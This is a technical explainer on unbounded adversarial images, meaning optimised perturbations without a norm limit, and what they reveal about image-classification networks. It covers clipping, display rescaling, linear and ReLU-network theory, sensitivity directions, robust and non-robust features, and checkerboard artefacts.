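# Unbounded Adversarial Images: What Perturbations Without a Norm Limit Show About a Vision Model

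## What an unbounded adversarial image is and how it is made

An unbounded adversarial image is a picture that an optimisation procedure has altered to raise one number inside an image-recognition network. The number can be the network's score for a class, such as "ostrich", or the activity of a single internal neuron. The procedure changes the picture's pixels, with no effective limit on how much the result may differ from the starting picture. Researchers examine the finished picture, or how it differs from the starting picture, for evidence of what the network responds to.

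The practice has no settled name. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) uses the term "large adversarial perturbations". The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "rubbish examples" and "fooling examples". The Distill article *Feature Visualization* (2017) places such images at the unregularised end of its range of methods. The best-known related image is the ordinary adversarial example, a photograph with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a network mislabel it. An unbounded adversarial image leaves the change visible, because the change is what people want to see.

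### Networks, gradients and distances

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns one score per class. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, commonly take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. In this report, each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness) unless stated otherwise.

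A network has layers of neurons between its input and its output. A neuron is one number that the network computes from the layer before it, and its value for a given image is its activation. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image. Each filter produces a channel, and a neuron in this kind of network is one channel at one position. The last layer holds the class scores, or logits. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

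Training calculates how the network's error would change with each weight. The same calculation with the weights frozen gives the derivative of any score or activation with respect to each pixel value. These 150,528 derivatives make up the gradient with respect to the pixels. A positive entry means a slight increase in that value would raise the output, and a large entry means the output is sensitive to it. The gradient holds only near the image it was computed for, and a different image has a different gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes it as the weights of a linear approximation to the class score near a given image.

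The perturbation, written *d* below, is the value-by-value difference between a changed image and its starting image. Two common measures of its length are the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change. The two can differ greatly. Turning one value from 0 to 1 gives a length of 1 under both, but raising all 150,528 values by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 3.9.

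### From the bounded attack to the unbounded loop

A standard attack on a classifier solves this problem, where *x* is the starting image, *f* the output of interest and ε the norm bound:

maximise *f*(*x* + *d*) subject to ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε

The usual method is projected gradient ascent, which most papers call projected gradient descent, or PGD, because they minimise a loss instead of maximising a score. After each step along the gradient, the method shrinks *d* back to the bound if its length exceeds ε, which is called projection or norm clipping. Adversarial training runs this attack during training and updates the weights on the perturbed images. This produces a robust network, whereas a standard network is trained only on ordinary images.

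Removing the projection leaves the following loop.

1. Freeze the network's weights and choose the output *f* to raise.
2. Choose a starting image *x*, keep a copy of it, and set *d* to zero.
3. Run *x* + *d* through the network and compute the gradient *g* of *f* with respect to the pixels.
4. Add a step to *d*, for instance α · *g* / ‖*g*‖₂, which always has length α.
5. Reset any value of *x* + *d* below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, and recompute *d* as the difference from the copy.
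6. Return to step 3 until the stopping rule applies.
7. Display *x* + *d*, or rescale *d* and display that.

The bounded attack differs only in having one extra line between steps 4 and 5, which multiplies *d* by ε / ‖*d*‖₂ whenever ‖*d*‖₂ exceeds ε. Nguyen and colleagues use ε₁ in the unconstrained loop for the step size, not for a norm bound.

### Origins

The loop predates adversarial examples. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) studied what neurons beyond the first layer compute by searching for the input that activates a given neuron most, a method it called activation maximisation. The networks were trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12 patches of natural images. Starting from random noise, the researchers followed the gradient until the activation had almost stopped rising, and after each step they rescaled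 the whole image to the average length of the images in the dataset. This fixed the norm of the image, not of the perturbation. They did not clip pixel values in the final method because keeping them between 0 and 1 had made the digit results worse. They were surprised that most of the nine random starts per neuron led to roughly the same pattern.

Four years later, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed nearly the reverse problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified photograph and looked for the smallest L2 perturbation that would give it a chosen wrong label, with every pixel held between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classification loss, and searched for the lowest weight on size at which the label flipped. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled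 photographs of unrelated things "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps on a screen. They called the altered images adversarial examples. An unbounded adversarial image combines the two approaches, since it maximises an output, as in 2009, and very often starts from a photograph, as in 2013.

### When a large bound is no bound

A paper may state a norm bound and still produce unbounded images, because pixel clipping already limits how far an image can change. Clipping confines the image to a box with 150,528 dimensions and sides of length 1. The two most distant points in that box are opposite corners, such as an all-black and an all-white image, and the L2 distance between them is √150,528, or about 388. An L2 bound of 388 or more therefore excludes no valid image of this size.

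For most starting images, even the farthest valid image is closer than that. Every valid image lies within 194 of a uniform mid-grey image. Two images of independent random noise are typically about 158 apart.

A bound of 40 is therefore a real restriction at this size. It permits a typical change of about 0.10 per value, or 26 brightness steps, and an optimiser that keeps taking ascent steps will reach it. Goodwin and colleagues, by contrast, give "K=1000 steps and ε=500" as example settings for a large perturbation. Their networks for the larger of two datasets take 224-by-224 crops, and their training algorithm assumes pixels between 0 and 1. With pixels clipped to that range inside the loop, the bound of 500 can never take effect.

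The effect of a bound depends on the pixel scale and the image size, so the units need checking each time. If the pixels ran from 0 to 255, the box's diagonal would be about 98,900, and a bound of 500 would be a small perturbation, equivalent to just under 2 on the 0-to-1 scale. The same paper's robust network was trained on these images with ε = 3, which makes sense only on the 0-to-1 scale. On that scale, a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values and a diagonal of about 55. No such image is more than about 28 from mid-grey, so a bound of 40 would not limit a perturbation that starts there.

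An L-infinity bound has no effect once it reaches 1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or 255 on the 0-to-255 scale. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give their bounds in 0-to-255 units and use values up to 32. Their ε of 16 is 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale, and a perturbation that changed every value by that amount would have an L2 length of about 24.

### Norm clipping, pixel clipping and rescaling for display

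Norm clipping, pixel clipping and rescaling for display all change the numbers in a perturbation, and researchers do not always report which they used. Both kinds of clipping happen inside the optimisation loop, so they alter its path. Rescaling happens once, afterwards, and the network never receives the rescaled perturbation. It is necessary because a perturbation has negative values, which a screen cannot show. The usual convention maps zero to mid-grey. In the table, *s* is the standard deviation of the perturbation's values and *k* is a small number such as 3.

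| Operation | Rule | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping, L2 | Multiply *d* by ε / ‖*d*‖₂ if it is too long | The length of *d* |
| Norm clipping, L-infinity | Limit each value of *d* to between −ε and ε | Differences among values beyond ε |
| Pixel clipping | Limit each value of *x* + *d* to between 0 and 1 | Any change for which the starting pixel had no room |
| Display, division by the maximum | Show 0.5 + *d* / (2 × largest absolute value) | Absolute size |
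| Display, division by a few standard deviations | Show 0.5 + *d* / (2*ks*), limited to between 0 and 1 | Absolute size, and differences among the extreme values |
| Display, tenfold amplification | Show 0.5 + 10*d*, limited to between 0 and 1 | Differences among values beyond 0.05 |

Clipping the L2 norm of *d* once preserves the sign of every value and the ratios between values, so the pattern stays the same. But clipping at every step keeps the image near its starting point, where the gradients may differ from those farther out, so the final pattern may differ from that of an unclipped run.

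Clipping pixel values to the range 0 to 1 can leave an outline of the starting photograph in the raw perturbation, even if the gradient contained no such outline. If the optimiser raises two pixel values by 0.3, one from 0.5 and the other from 0.9, the recorded changes are 0.3 and 0.1. Bright regions therefore lose part of their upward changes, and dark regions lose part of their downward ones. Starting from a mid-grey image avoids this because every pixel value has the same room to move in both directions.

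When a perturbation is divided by its maximum for display, one extreme value can make everything else hard to see. If a single value changed by 0.8 and the rest by at most 0.02, the rest appear within about three brightness steps of grey. Dividing by a few standard deviations keeps the faint detail visible but turns the extremes black or white. Under both rules, a small perturbation and a large one can appear at the same contrast, so readers can't tell from the pictures which of two networks needed the larger change unless the caption gives the scale. Multiplying every perturbation by the same factor preserves that comparison. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied their differences by ten, shifted them by 128 and clamped them, which suits changes of a few brightness steps. Applied to an unbounded perturbation, where changes can approach 1, this method would produce mostly saturated colour.

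Some figures also discard the sign. For a second network, Szegedy and colleagues showed the magnified absolute difference, so brightened and darkened patches look alike. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps show the gradient, but keep only its largest magnitude across the three colour channels, so they lose both colour and sign.

Rescaling a perturbation is not a substitute for running the loop longer. Amplifying a small perturbation tenfold enlarges a pattern that the optimiser found near the starting image, while an unbounded run keeps recomputing the gradient as the image moves away from that starting point.

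### Choices that change the picture

With the bound gone, a handful of settings that look like technical detail decide much of what the viewer sees.

The starting image can remain visible in the result. A photograph usually does in part, so the raw perturbation is easier to inspect, subject to the clipping effect just described. Random noise contains no familiar object that could be mistaken for part of the perturbation, but the noise itself can survive into the final picture. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end. They also subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared L2 norm of the image from the class score. This penalty is a mild image prior, which is any constraint or penalty that pulls the result towards the look of natural images. Unbounded adversarial images in the strict sense have no prior beyond pixel clipping.

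The form of the step also matters. A raw gradient step is long where the gradient is large and can be very short where it is small, so one step size may work for one neuron and fail for another. Dividing the gradient by its L2 norm, as Goodwin and colleagues do, fixes the step's length and keeps the relative sizes of the entries. Taking only the sign of each entry discards those relative sizes. A pixel with a gradient of one millionth then changes as much as the most influential pixel, and the perturbation spreads over regions that barely affect the output. In the iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, each sign step changes every value by one brightness level, which for a 224-by-224 image is an L2 distance of about 1.5. Sign steps are probably a poor choice for seeing where a network is sensitive.

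Raising the class score and raising the class probability are also different goals. An optimiser can increase the probability of "ostrich" by suppressing the evidence for every other class, without adding anything ostrich-like. Simonyan and colleagues chose the score before the softmax for this reason, and reported that maximising the probability gave visually poor results. *Feature Visualization* records the same experience but adds a rival explanation, that the softmax is simply hard to optimise through. The formulas that Nguyen and colleagues set out favour that second reading, at least in part. The gradient of the probability of class *i* is

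*pᵢ* × (gradient of score *i* − average gradient of all scores, weighted by their probabilities)

If *pᵢ* starts at one in a million, an unnormalised step is a million times too small and the image hardly moves. The gradient of the logarithm of the probability is the same expression without the factor *pᵢ*, and the survey reports that it works well. Normalised or sign steps remove the difference between the two gradients, because the factor changes only the gradient's length. The subtraction remains, so a probability objective still rewards evidence against rival classes. The raw score has the opposite weakness. Maximising "hartebeest" tends to raise "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike, and the picture may show little that is particular to either.

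Finally, the stopping rule can act as a hidden bound. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation levelled off, while Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would flip the label. A run that stops as soon as the network is 99 per cent confident may end after a change no one can see, even though its formula contains no ε. The number of steps also limits the change, since ten steps of length 0.5 cannot move an image farther than 5. A claim that an image is unbounded therefore needs to include the step size, the number of steps and preferably the final length of *d*.

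### Unrestricted adversarial examples are something else

"Unrestricted adversarial examples" have a similar name but belong to a different line of research. They also have no norm bound, but they are meant to fool a model with images that look natural to people. The term came into use in 2018, in part through *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), which set up a contest for defences. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines one as any image that looks realistic to people but that a classifier labels differently from a human judge. Song and colleagues generated theirs from scratch with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images. One of their targets was a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that small perturbations would succeed at most 5.8 per cent of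 the time. Human raters assigned 88.8 per cent of the images it misclassified to the intended digit. This did not contradict the guarantee, which did not cover images generated from scratch.

Later definitions are stricter. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) requires that people give the changed image the same label as the original, that the model get it wrong, and that people rate it as no more "modified" than an untouched image, within a set tolerance. Attacks seem to have trouble meeting the last condition. In a study with 346 participants, people noticed the changes made by all six attacks tested, three based on colour and three on diffusion models. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) still makes the same distinction between bounded and unrestricted attacks.

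An unbounded adversarial image does not have to keep the label people would give the original or look realistic. If an optimiser starts from an image of a dog, raises the network's score for "ostrich" and an ostrich appears, the result fails the SCOOTER definition, because people would now call it an ostrich too. That is the interesting outcome for someone studying the network. An image of coloured static also falls outside the definition of Song and colleagues, because it does not look like a realistic picture of anything.

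The two practices occasionally overlap. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers by recolouring photographs with a colourisation network. When they let the optimiser alter that network's weights freely, the colours stopped looking real but often matched the target class. Photographs pushed towards "golf cart" turned green, and when a photograph of a car was pushed towards "tench", a fish, the grey road turned blue.

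## What the mathematics says such an image should contain

For simple models, we can calculate what the optimisation loop will produce without running it. The simplest case is a linear unit, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, so that *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x*. Its gradient is *w* for every image. Each step of gradient ascent therefore adds a multiple of the same vector, and the perturbation is a scaled copy of the weights.

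### A linear unit with four pixels

If *w* = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, −0.05) and every pixel starts at mid-grey, 0.5, the output is 0.125. If raw gradient steps add up to a factor of 1, so that *d* = *w*, the image becomes (0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.45). The output rises by ‖*w*‖₂² = 0.2125, to 0.3375. Subtracting 0.5 from each pixel recovers the weights exactly.

Without pixel clipping, the output would rise without limit, and only the stopping rule would end the run. At a factor of 10, the unclipped image would be (4.5, −1.5, 1.5, 0). Clipping changes this to (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives an output of 0.5, the highest any valid image can reach. The clipped image still shows the signs of the weights but not their relative sizes, since weights of 0.4 and 0.1 both give a white pixel.

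The four pixels hit their limits at factors of 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10. At a factor of 3, the image is (1, 0, 0.8, 0.35). A series of frames from the run therefore keeps information that the last frame has lost.

The last frame is also identical to the one sign steps produce, because its perturbation is 0.5 times the sign of each weight. Steps along the true gradient preserve the weights' relative sizes only while most pixels still have room to move. A run that starts from a photograph *x* also ends at (1, 0, 1, 0), but its raw perturbation is 1 − *x* where the weight is positive and −*x* where it is negative. By then, the outline left by clipping has become a complete negative of the photograph.

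An image can represent a model's weights correctly and still be unreadable to people. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This kind of model computes a linear function of the pixels and converts the result into a probability with a fixed curve. Under an L-infinity bound, the most damaging perturbation for such a model is exactly the sign of its weights. With a bound of 0.25, this perturbation raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, yet people could not easily see that the pattern was related to 3s and 7s. So an image that looks like noise is not evidence that the optimiser failed, even for a model with no hidden layers.

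### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear unit to explain why such small perturbations work. Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. The best choice is to raise every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel with a negative weight by ε. If there are *n* pixel values and the mean size of a weight is *m*, the output grows by

ε × *m* × *n*

The largest change to any single value stays at ε however big the image is, but the effect on the output grows with the number of values, *n*. In an image of 150,528 values, changing every value by one brightness step (1/255) in line with the sign of its weight moves the output by about 590 times the mean weight. Taking a single value with an average weight from black to full brightness moves the output by just the mean weight. Changes with random signs mostly cancel. If the weights are all about the same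 size, random changes of one brightness step typically move the output by about 1.5 times the mean weight, about 388 times less than the aligned changes.

The argument is exact for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are close enough to linear for it to apply to them too, partly because designers choose components that behave linearly, which makes training easier. They tested this by taking a single step along the sign of the gradient of the training loss. On handwritten digits, with a bound of 0.25, the step made a maxout network (whose neurons each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassify 89.4 per cent of images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. One step would be unlikely to work so reliably if the gradient changed completely within that distance. The result supports near-linearity over a short distance, but an unbounded run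 goes much farther.

A unit that draws on very many inputs may depend only slightly on each one. A long optimization run with pixel clipping then pushes all those small contributions to full contrast. The contrast of the final pattern therefore does not show how much any one part of it matters to the output.

### Networks that are linear in pieces

Many image networks put a ReLU (rectified linear unit) after each layer. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so for any given image each ReLU is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network is a chain of matrix multiplications with some constants added. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write its derivatives as

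*J*(*x*) = *W*ᴸ · Φᴸ⁻¹ · *W*ᴸ⁻¹ · … · Φ¹ · *W*¹

Each *W* is the weight matrix of one of the *L* layers. Each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. The formula describes the network exactly until the image changes enough to switch a ReLU on or off. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the space of all images as tiled by convex polytopes, the many-dimensional relatives of polygons, with the network applying one linear function plus a constant on each tile.

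On any one tile, the network behaves like the linear unit above, and the gradient of a class score corresponds to *w*. *Mad Max* (2018) calls this gradient a signal-dependent template because the network in effect multiplies the image by it, and the template may differ between images. For networks with smoothly curved activation functions, the template is only an approximation.

A small example shows what happens when the loop crosses from one tile to another. Let a network have two pixels and two hidden neurons:

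- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.2)
- output = *h*₁ + 2*h*₂

At the grey start (0.5, 0.5), *h*₂ is off, the output is 0.25 and the gradient, which is the local template, is (1, −0.5). Gradient ascent therefore brightens the first pixel and darkens the second until it reaches (0.9, 0.3), where the output is 0.75 and *h*₂ switches on. The gradient becomes (3, 1.5), so the second pixel starts to brighten. The run ends at (1, 1) with an output of 2.1. The total perturbation is (0.5, 0.5), and its second entry has the opposite sign to that of the starting template.

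In general, ignoring clipping, the perturbation is a weighted sum of the templates on all the tiles that the path crossed. Raw gradient steps give more weight to tiles where the gradient is steep. Normalised steps weight each tile by the length of path inside it. Either way, the final image depends on the whole path, so it may not show how the network responds near the starting image. A different start or step size may also produce a different path.

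Roth and colleagues measured how quickly the template changes in seven-layer networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They moved test images away from their starting points and compared the last hidden layer's activations with those predicted by the Jacobian at the starting point. The standard network departed from the prediction at much smaller perturbations than the robust network, which stayed nearly linear up to about the perturbation size used in its training.

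They also added noise and counted how many ReLUs kept their state. Adversarial training enlarged the tiles around test images but did not change those around images of uniform random noise. The larger tiles therefore probably help little in a run that starts from noise or soon moves away from photographs.

### Directions of greatest sensitivity

A layer of neurons, or the full set of class scores, has many outputs, each with its own gradient. The Jacobian *J* stacks these gradients into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pixel value. For a small perturbation *d*, the product *Jd* gives the change in every output. The leading singular vector (strictly, the right singular vector) is the direction *d* of length 1 that makes ‖*Jd*‖₂ as large as possible, and the leading singular value is that maximum. Each later singular vector maximizes ‖*Jd*‖₂ among the directions of length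 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones.

With a single output, the leading singular vector is the gradient divided by its length. With two neurons whose gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the leading singular vector is (1, 0), with a singular value of about 4.24, and the second is (0, 1), with a singular value of about 1.41. The leading vector lies along the component the two gradients share and matches neither gradient. The sign of a singular vector *d* is arbitrary because *d* and −*d* change the outputs by the same amount. Swapping light and dark in a picture of a singular vector therefore makes no difference.

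These directions seem to matter for attacks. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 pointed mostly along the leading singular vectors. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), seven directions out of a possible 784 accounted for about two thirds of the adversarial effect, while removing seven random directions had almost no effect. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) computed generalised singular vectors for hidden layers of three ImageNet networks, using 64 images at once. These vectors showed regular visual patterns, some of which resembled published visualisations of an early edge-detecting layer. Each pattern describes a whole layer's response across many images, so it does not show what most activates a single neuron or class.

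"Greatest sensitivity" also depends on how one measures the length of a perturbation. A formula that Roth and colleagues derive gives these answers for the four-pixel unit:

| Measure of length | Steepest direction of length 1 | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of absolute changes) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.40 |
| L2 | (0.87, −0.43, 0.22, −0.11) | 0.46 |
| L-infinity | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.75 |

All three rows describe the same unit, but one picture shows a single pixel, another shows the weights, and the last shows only their signs. *Feature Visualization* adds that describing an image by spatial frequencies instead of pixels also changes the steepest direction, but does not move the maxima.

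Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, avoid one arbitrary choice by measuring changes in the predicted probabilities instead of the raw scores. Their Fisher information matrix is

*F*(*x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ *g*ᵢ *g*ᵢᵀ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of class *i* and *g*ᵢ is the gradient of its logarithm. For a small perturbation, ½ *d*ᵀ*Fd* approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart they are. The leading eigenvector of *F* is the direction that changes the probabilities fastest.

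The matrix is *F* = *J*ᵀ(diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ)*J*, where *J* is the Jacobian of the class scores. A class with almost no probability therefore has little effect on *F*, whereas the singular vectors of *J* give every class score equal weight. With *C* classes, *F* has at most *C* − 1 sensitive directions, so at most 999 for ImageNet and one for a two-class task. In the two-class case, that direction is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which is also the pattern that the first step of the loop would draw if it maximised that difference.

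Sengupta and Anastasio used the leading eigenvectors to split medical images into a sensitive component and the remainder. For two classes, the sensitive component is a multiple of the gradient, so its map shows the same pattern as a gradient map. In simulated brain scans with a faint signal inserted at a known place, a shallow network's sensitive component was concentrated near the signal. On chest X-rays, VGG16 and ResNet18 detected enlarged hearts about equally well, but in the examples shown, VGG16's map followed the heart's borders more closely and ResNet18's was more spread out. These maps are averages over ten training runs. Averaging tends to cancel patterns peculiar to one run, so the maps are weak evidence of how readable a single network's map would be.

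They also recomputed the maps after one sign-gradient attack step. For chest X-rays and retinal scans, the correlation between the maps before and after the step was close to zero. This fits their warning that the method is strictly local, and it suggests that the end of a thousand-step run probably won't show the template at the starting image.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

A gradient shows which inputs a classifier uses, but not why training led it to use them. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial dataset in which the answer follows from the data alone. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and *d* + 1 input numbers (here *d* is a count, not the perturbation):

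- *x*₁ equals *y* with probability *p*, say 0.95, and −*y* otherwise.
- Each of the other *d* inputs comes from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is small, on the order of 1/√*d*.

Suppose *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak input has the right sign only 51.2 per cent of the time. The average of all the weak inputs has the right sign 99.87 per cent of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise but keeps the small shift. A classifier that averages the weak inputs and ignores the strong input *x*₁ is therefore more accurate than one that relies on *x*₁, which is right 95 per cent of the time.

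An attacker who may change each input by 0.06 can shift every weak input from a mean of 0.03*y* to a mean of −0.03*y*. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.13 per cent of the time. The weak inputs are non-robust features in the strict sense, since they predict the label but a small perturbation reverses them. The strong input hardly changes under the same attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces the trade-off on this dataset. With *p* at 0.95, any classifier that is right at least 99 per cent of the time on ordinary data is right at most 19 per cent of the time against an attack of size 2η or more.

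The averaging classifier has a gradient of zero for *x*₁ and 1/*d* for every other input, so a perturbation of L2 length 1 along that gradient would change each of the 10,000 weak inputs by 0.01. For a classifier that uses only the strong input, a perturbation of the same length would change only *x*₁. If the inputs were pixels and the optimisation continued until clipping stopped it, the averaging classifier's faint pattern would reach full contrast across the whole frame, while the other classifier's image would still have only one changed pixel.

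Classifiers that learn their weights behave similarly. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose training penalises large weights, for *p* up to 0.975 and a slightly larger η of 4/√*d*. Standard training gives every weak input the same weight, and together these weights determine nearly every answer. Adversarial training with a large enough bound sets all of these weights to zero.

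Their proof still allows a misleading picture. It guarantees only that the weak inputs together receive at least 1/√2 of the weight vector's length, so *x*₁ alone could receive as much as 1/√2. At that limit, with *d* at 10,000, the weight on *x*₁ would be 100 times the weight on any weak input. Scaled for display, the perturbation would be one bright dot on almost uniform grey, and a viewer would naturally conclude that the classifier relied on the dot when it was relying on the grey.

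"Robust" here also means robust under the L-infinity measure. Reversing a typical answer from the classifier that averages weak inputs takes a change of 0.03 in each of 10,000 inputs, an L2 length of 3. Reversing the strong input takes a length of only 1, so the averaging classifier is harder to fool under an L2 bound.

Tsipras and colleagues tested the mechanism on real images, using linear classifiers that separated handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the strength of the attack. Standard training on only a few well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, so the choice of features seems to matter more than the training method. These results are good evidence that the mechanism holds for linear models.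 Deep robust networks produce perturbations that resemble objects, but the toy dataset cannot explain why, because its strong feature is a single number with no visual appearance.

### Why strides and pooling produce checkerboards

Some patterns in a gradient come from the network's layout and would appear whatever the network had learned. Many convolutional layers shrink the image by moving their filter two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). If the filter is three pixels wide, neighbouring placements overlap by one pixel, so every second pixel along a row falls under two placements and the rest fall under one. Across rows and columns the counts multiply, so each pixel feeds into one, two or four outputs.

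The gradient at a pixel adds up contributions from every output that used it, and some pixels may be used by more outputs than others. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to this kind of uneven overlap in deconvolution, an operation also used to compute the gradient of a convolution. They trained image generators against a second network that judged the images. When the judging network's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images had strong artefacts that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary first layer, the artefacts were very mild.

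A filter width that the stride divides evenly removes the overlap but not always the pattern. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a minimal case, a 2-by-2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2. Each pixel falls under exactly one placement of the filter and is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 at one pixel in every 2-by-2 block and 1 at the other three. An extreme case is a 1-by-1 filter with a stride of 2, which *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) reports in the ResNet34 and ResNet50 networks it used. Such a layer reads a quarter of its input positions and passes no gradient to the rest.

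Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, produces a less regular pattern. The gradient flows only to the position that held the largest value, and that position varies from window to window. Odena and colleagues suspected that max pooling caused the messier high-frequency noise in optimised images. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) later supported this with measurements on a ResNet50, whose gradients had more high-frequency content with max pooling than with average pooling.

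The gradient is correct even when it contains these patterns, which people call artefacts. If a pixel feeds into four outputs, the network's output can be more sensitive to it. But the grid is not something the network learned about ostriches. Because the grid stays at the same pixel positions throughout a run, it can remain when the templates are summed, while parts that change sign from tile to tile cancel. Odena and colleagues saw less of it in DeepDream, a 2015 method for exaggerating whatever a network responds to in a picture, when the software shifted the image at every step.

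Pixel clipping makes a grid in the sizes of the gradient fade as the image saturates. For example, two pixels with gradients of 4 and 1 both eventually turn white. But a grid in the signs, like the one from the 2-by-2 filter, ends up at full contrast.

### What the theory does not settle

The mathematics specifies the image exactly for an isolated linear unit and for one linear region of a ReLU network. For a long optimization run on a large trained network, it identifies what the final image might contain, but not how much of each component.

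*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same quantity to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If that quantity is 5 times the value of the top-left pixel, every class score's gradient increases by 5 at that pixel, and an image optimised for any class will have a bright top-left corner, even though the added quantity doesn't change the classifier's answers.

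This weakens the case for maximising raw scores, even though they tend to give better-looking pictures. The problem does not affect the difference between two class scores, where the added quantity cancels, or the Fisher matrix. The example shows only that a network can have a large shared component of this kind. Whether ordinary training produces one in real networks has to be tested.

Some of the image may also reflect chance, since in a finite dataset some pixels will correlate with the label by accident. Tsipras and colleagues note that standard training will give weight to these correlations too. A faint, spread-out pattern might therefore reflect thousands of real but weak features, or quirks of one training set, and the two could look the same. The pattern might also come from the way the network stores features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*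 (2025) attributes some successful perturbations to overlap between features that share neurons.

These predictions are somewhat less certain for newer architectures such as vision transformers, which split an image into square patches and combine information across them through a mechanism called attention. Vision transformers are not piecewise linear, so their gradients only approximate how the output changes, even for small changes to the image. Many of them use patches that don't overlap, so by the same reasoning as for the 2-by-2 filter, their gradients could contain a grid with the spacing of the patches, often 16 pixels. The later layers could strengthen or hide this grid.

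## What the images look like on ordinarily trained networks

On a standard network, the optimisation loop mostly produces images that look like static. *Feature Visualization*, by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, optimised images for neurons in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Without constraints, the images were full of noise and high-frequency patterns (patterns that change over just a few pixels), and the neurons responded to them strongly. The paper compares these images to optical illusions for a neural network. Carefully tuning the step size did not remove the noise.

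If the optimisation ran long enough, some of what the neuron detects in ordinary photographs tended to appear in the image, but high-frequency patterns still dominated. This observation rests on general experience and some example pictures, with no count of how many neurons showed such traces or how many steps it took. Still, a short run that ends in pure static is weak evidence that a neuron detects nothing recognisable.

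The article describes the patterns as a kind of cheating, because they activate neurons in ways that do not occur in real life. If that fully explained the patterns, we could learn little from the static about how a network handles photographs. Later experiments gave reasons to doubt at least part of this explanation.

### Recurring artefacts

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, had already listed extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs without global structure as common problems in such images. Their list drew on images from several groups, including Simonyan and colleagues, who used a mild image prior, so the repeated motifs can appear even with a mild prior.

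The pattern also fills the frame. Even if one part of the image shows the object that activates the neuron, the gradient at the other pixels is generally not zero, so the optimiser changes those pixels too, even when the gain is small. Repetition probably has a similar cause. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a second pair of fox ears can raise the "fox" score even though a real fox has only one pair.

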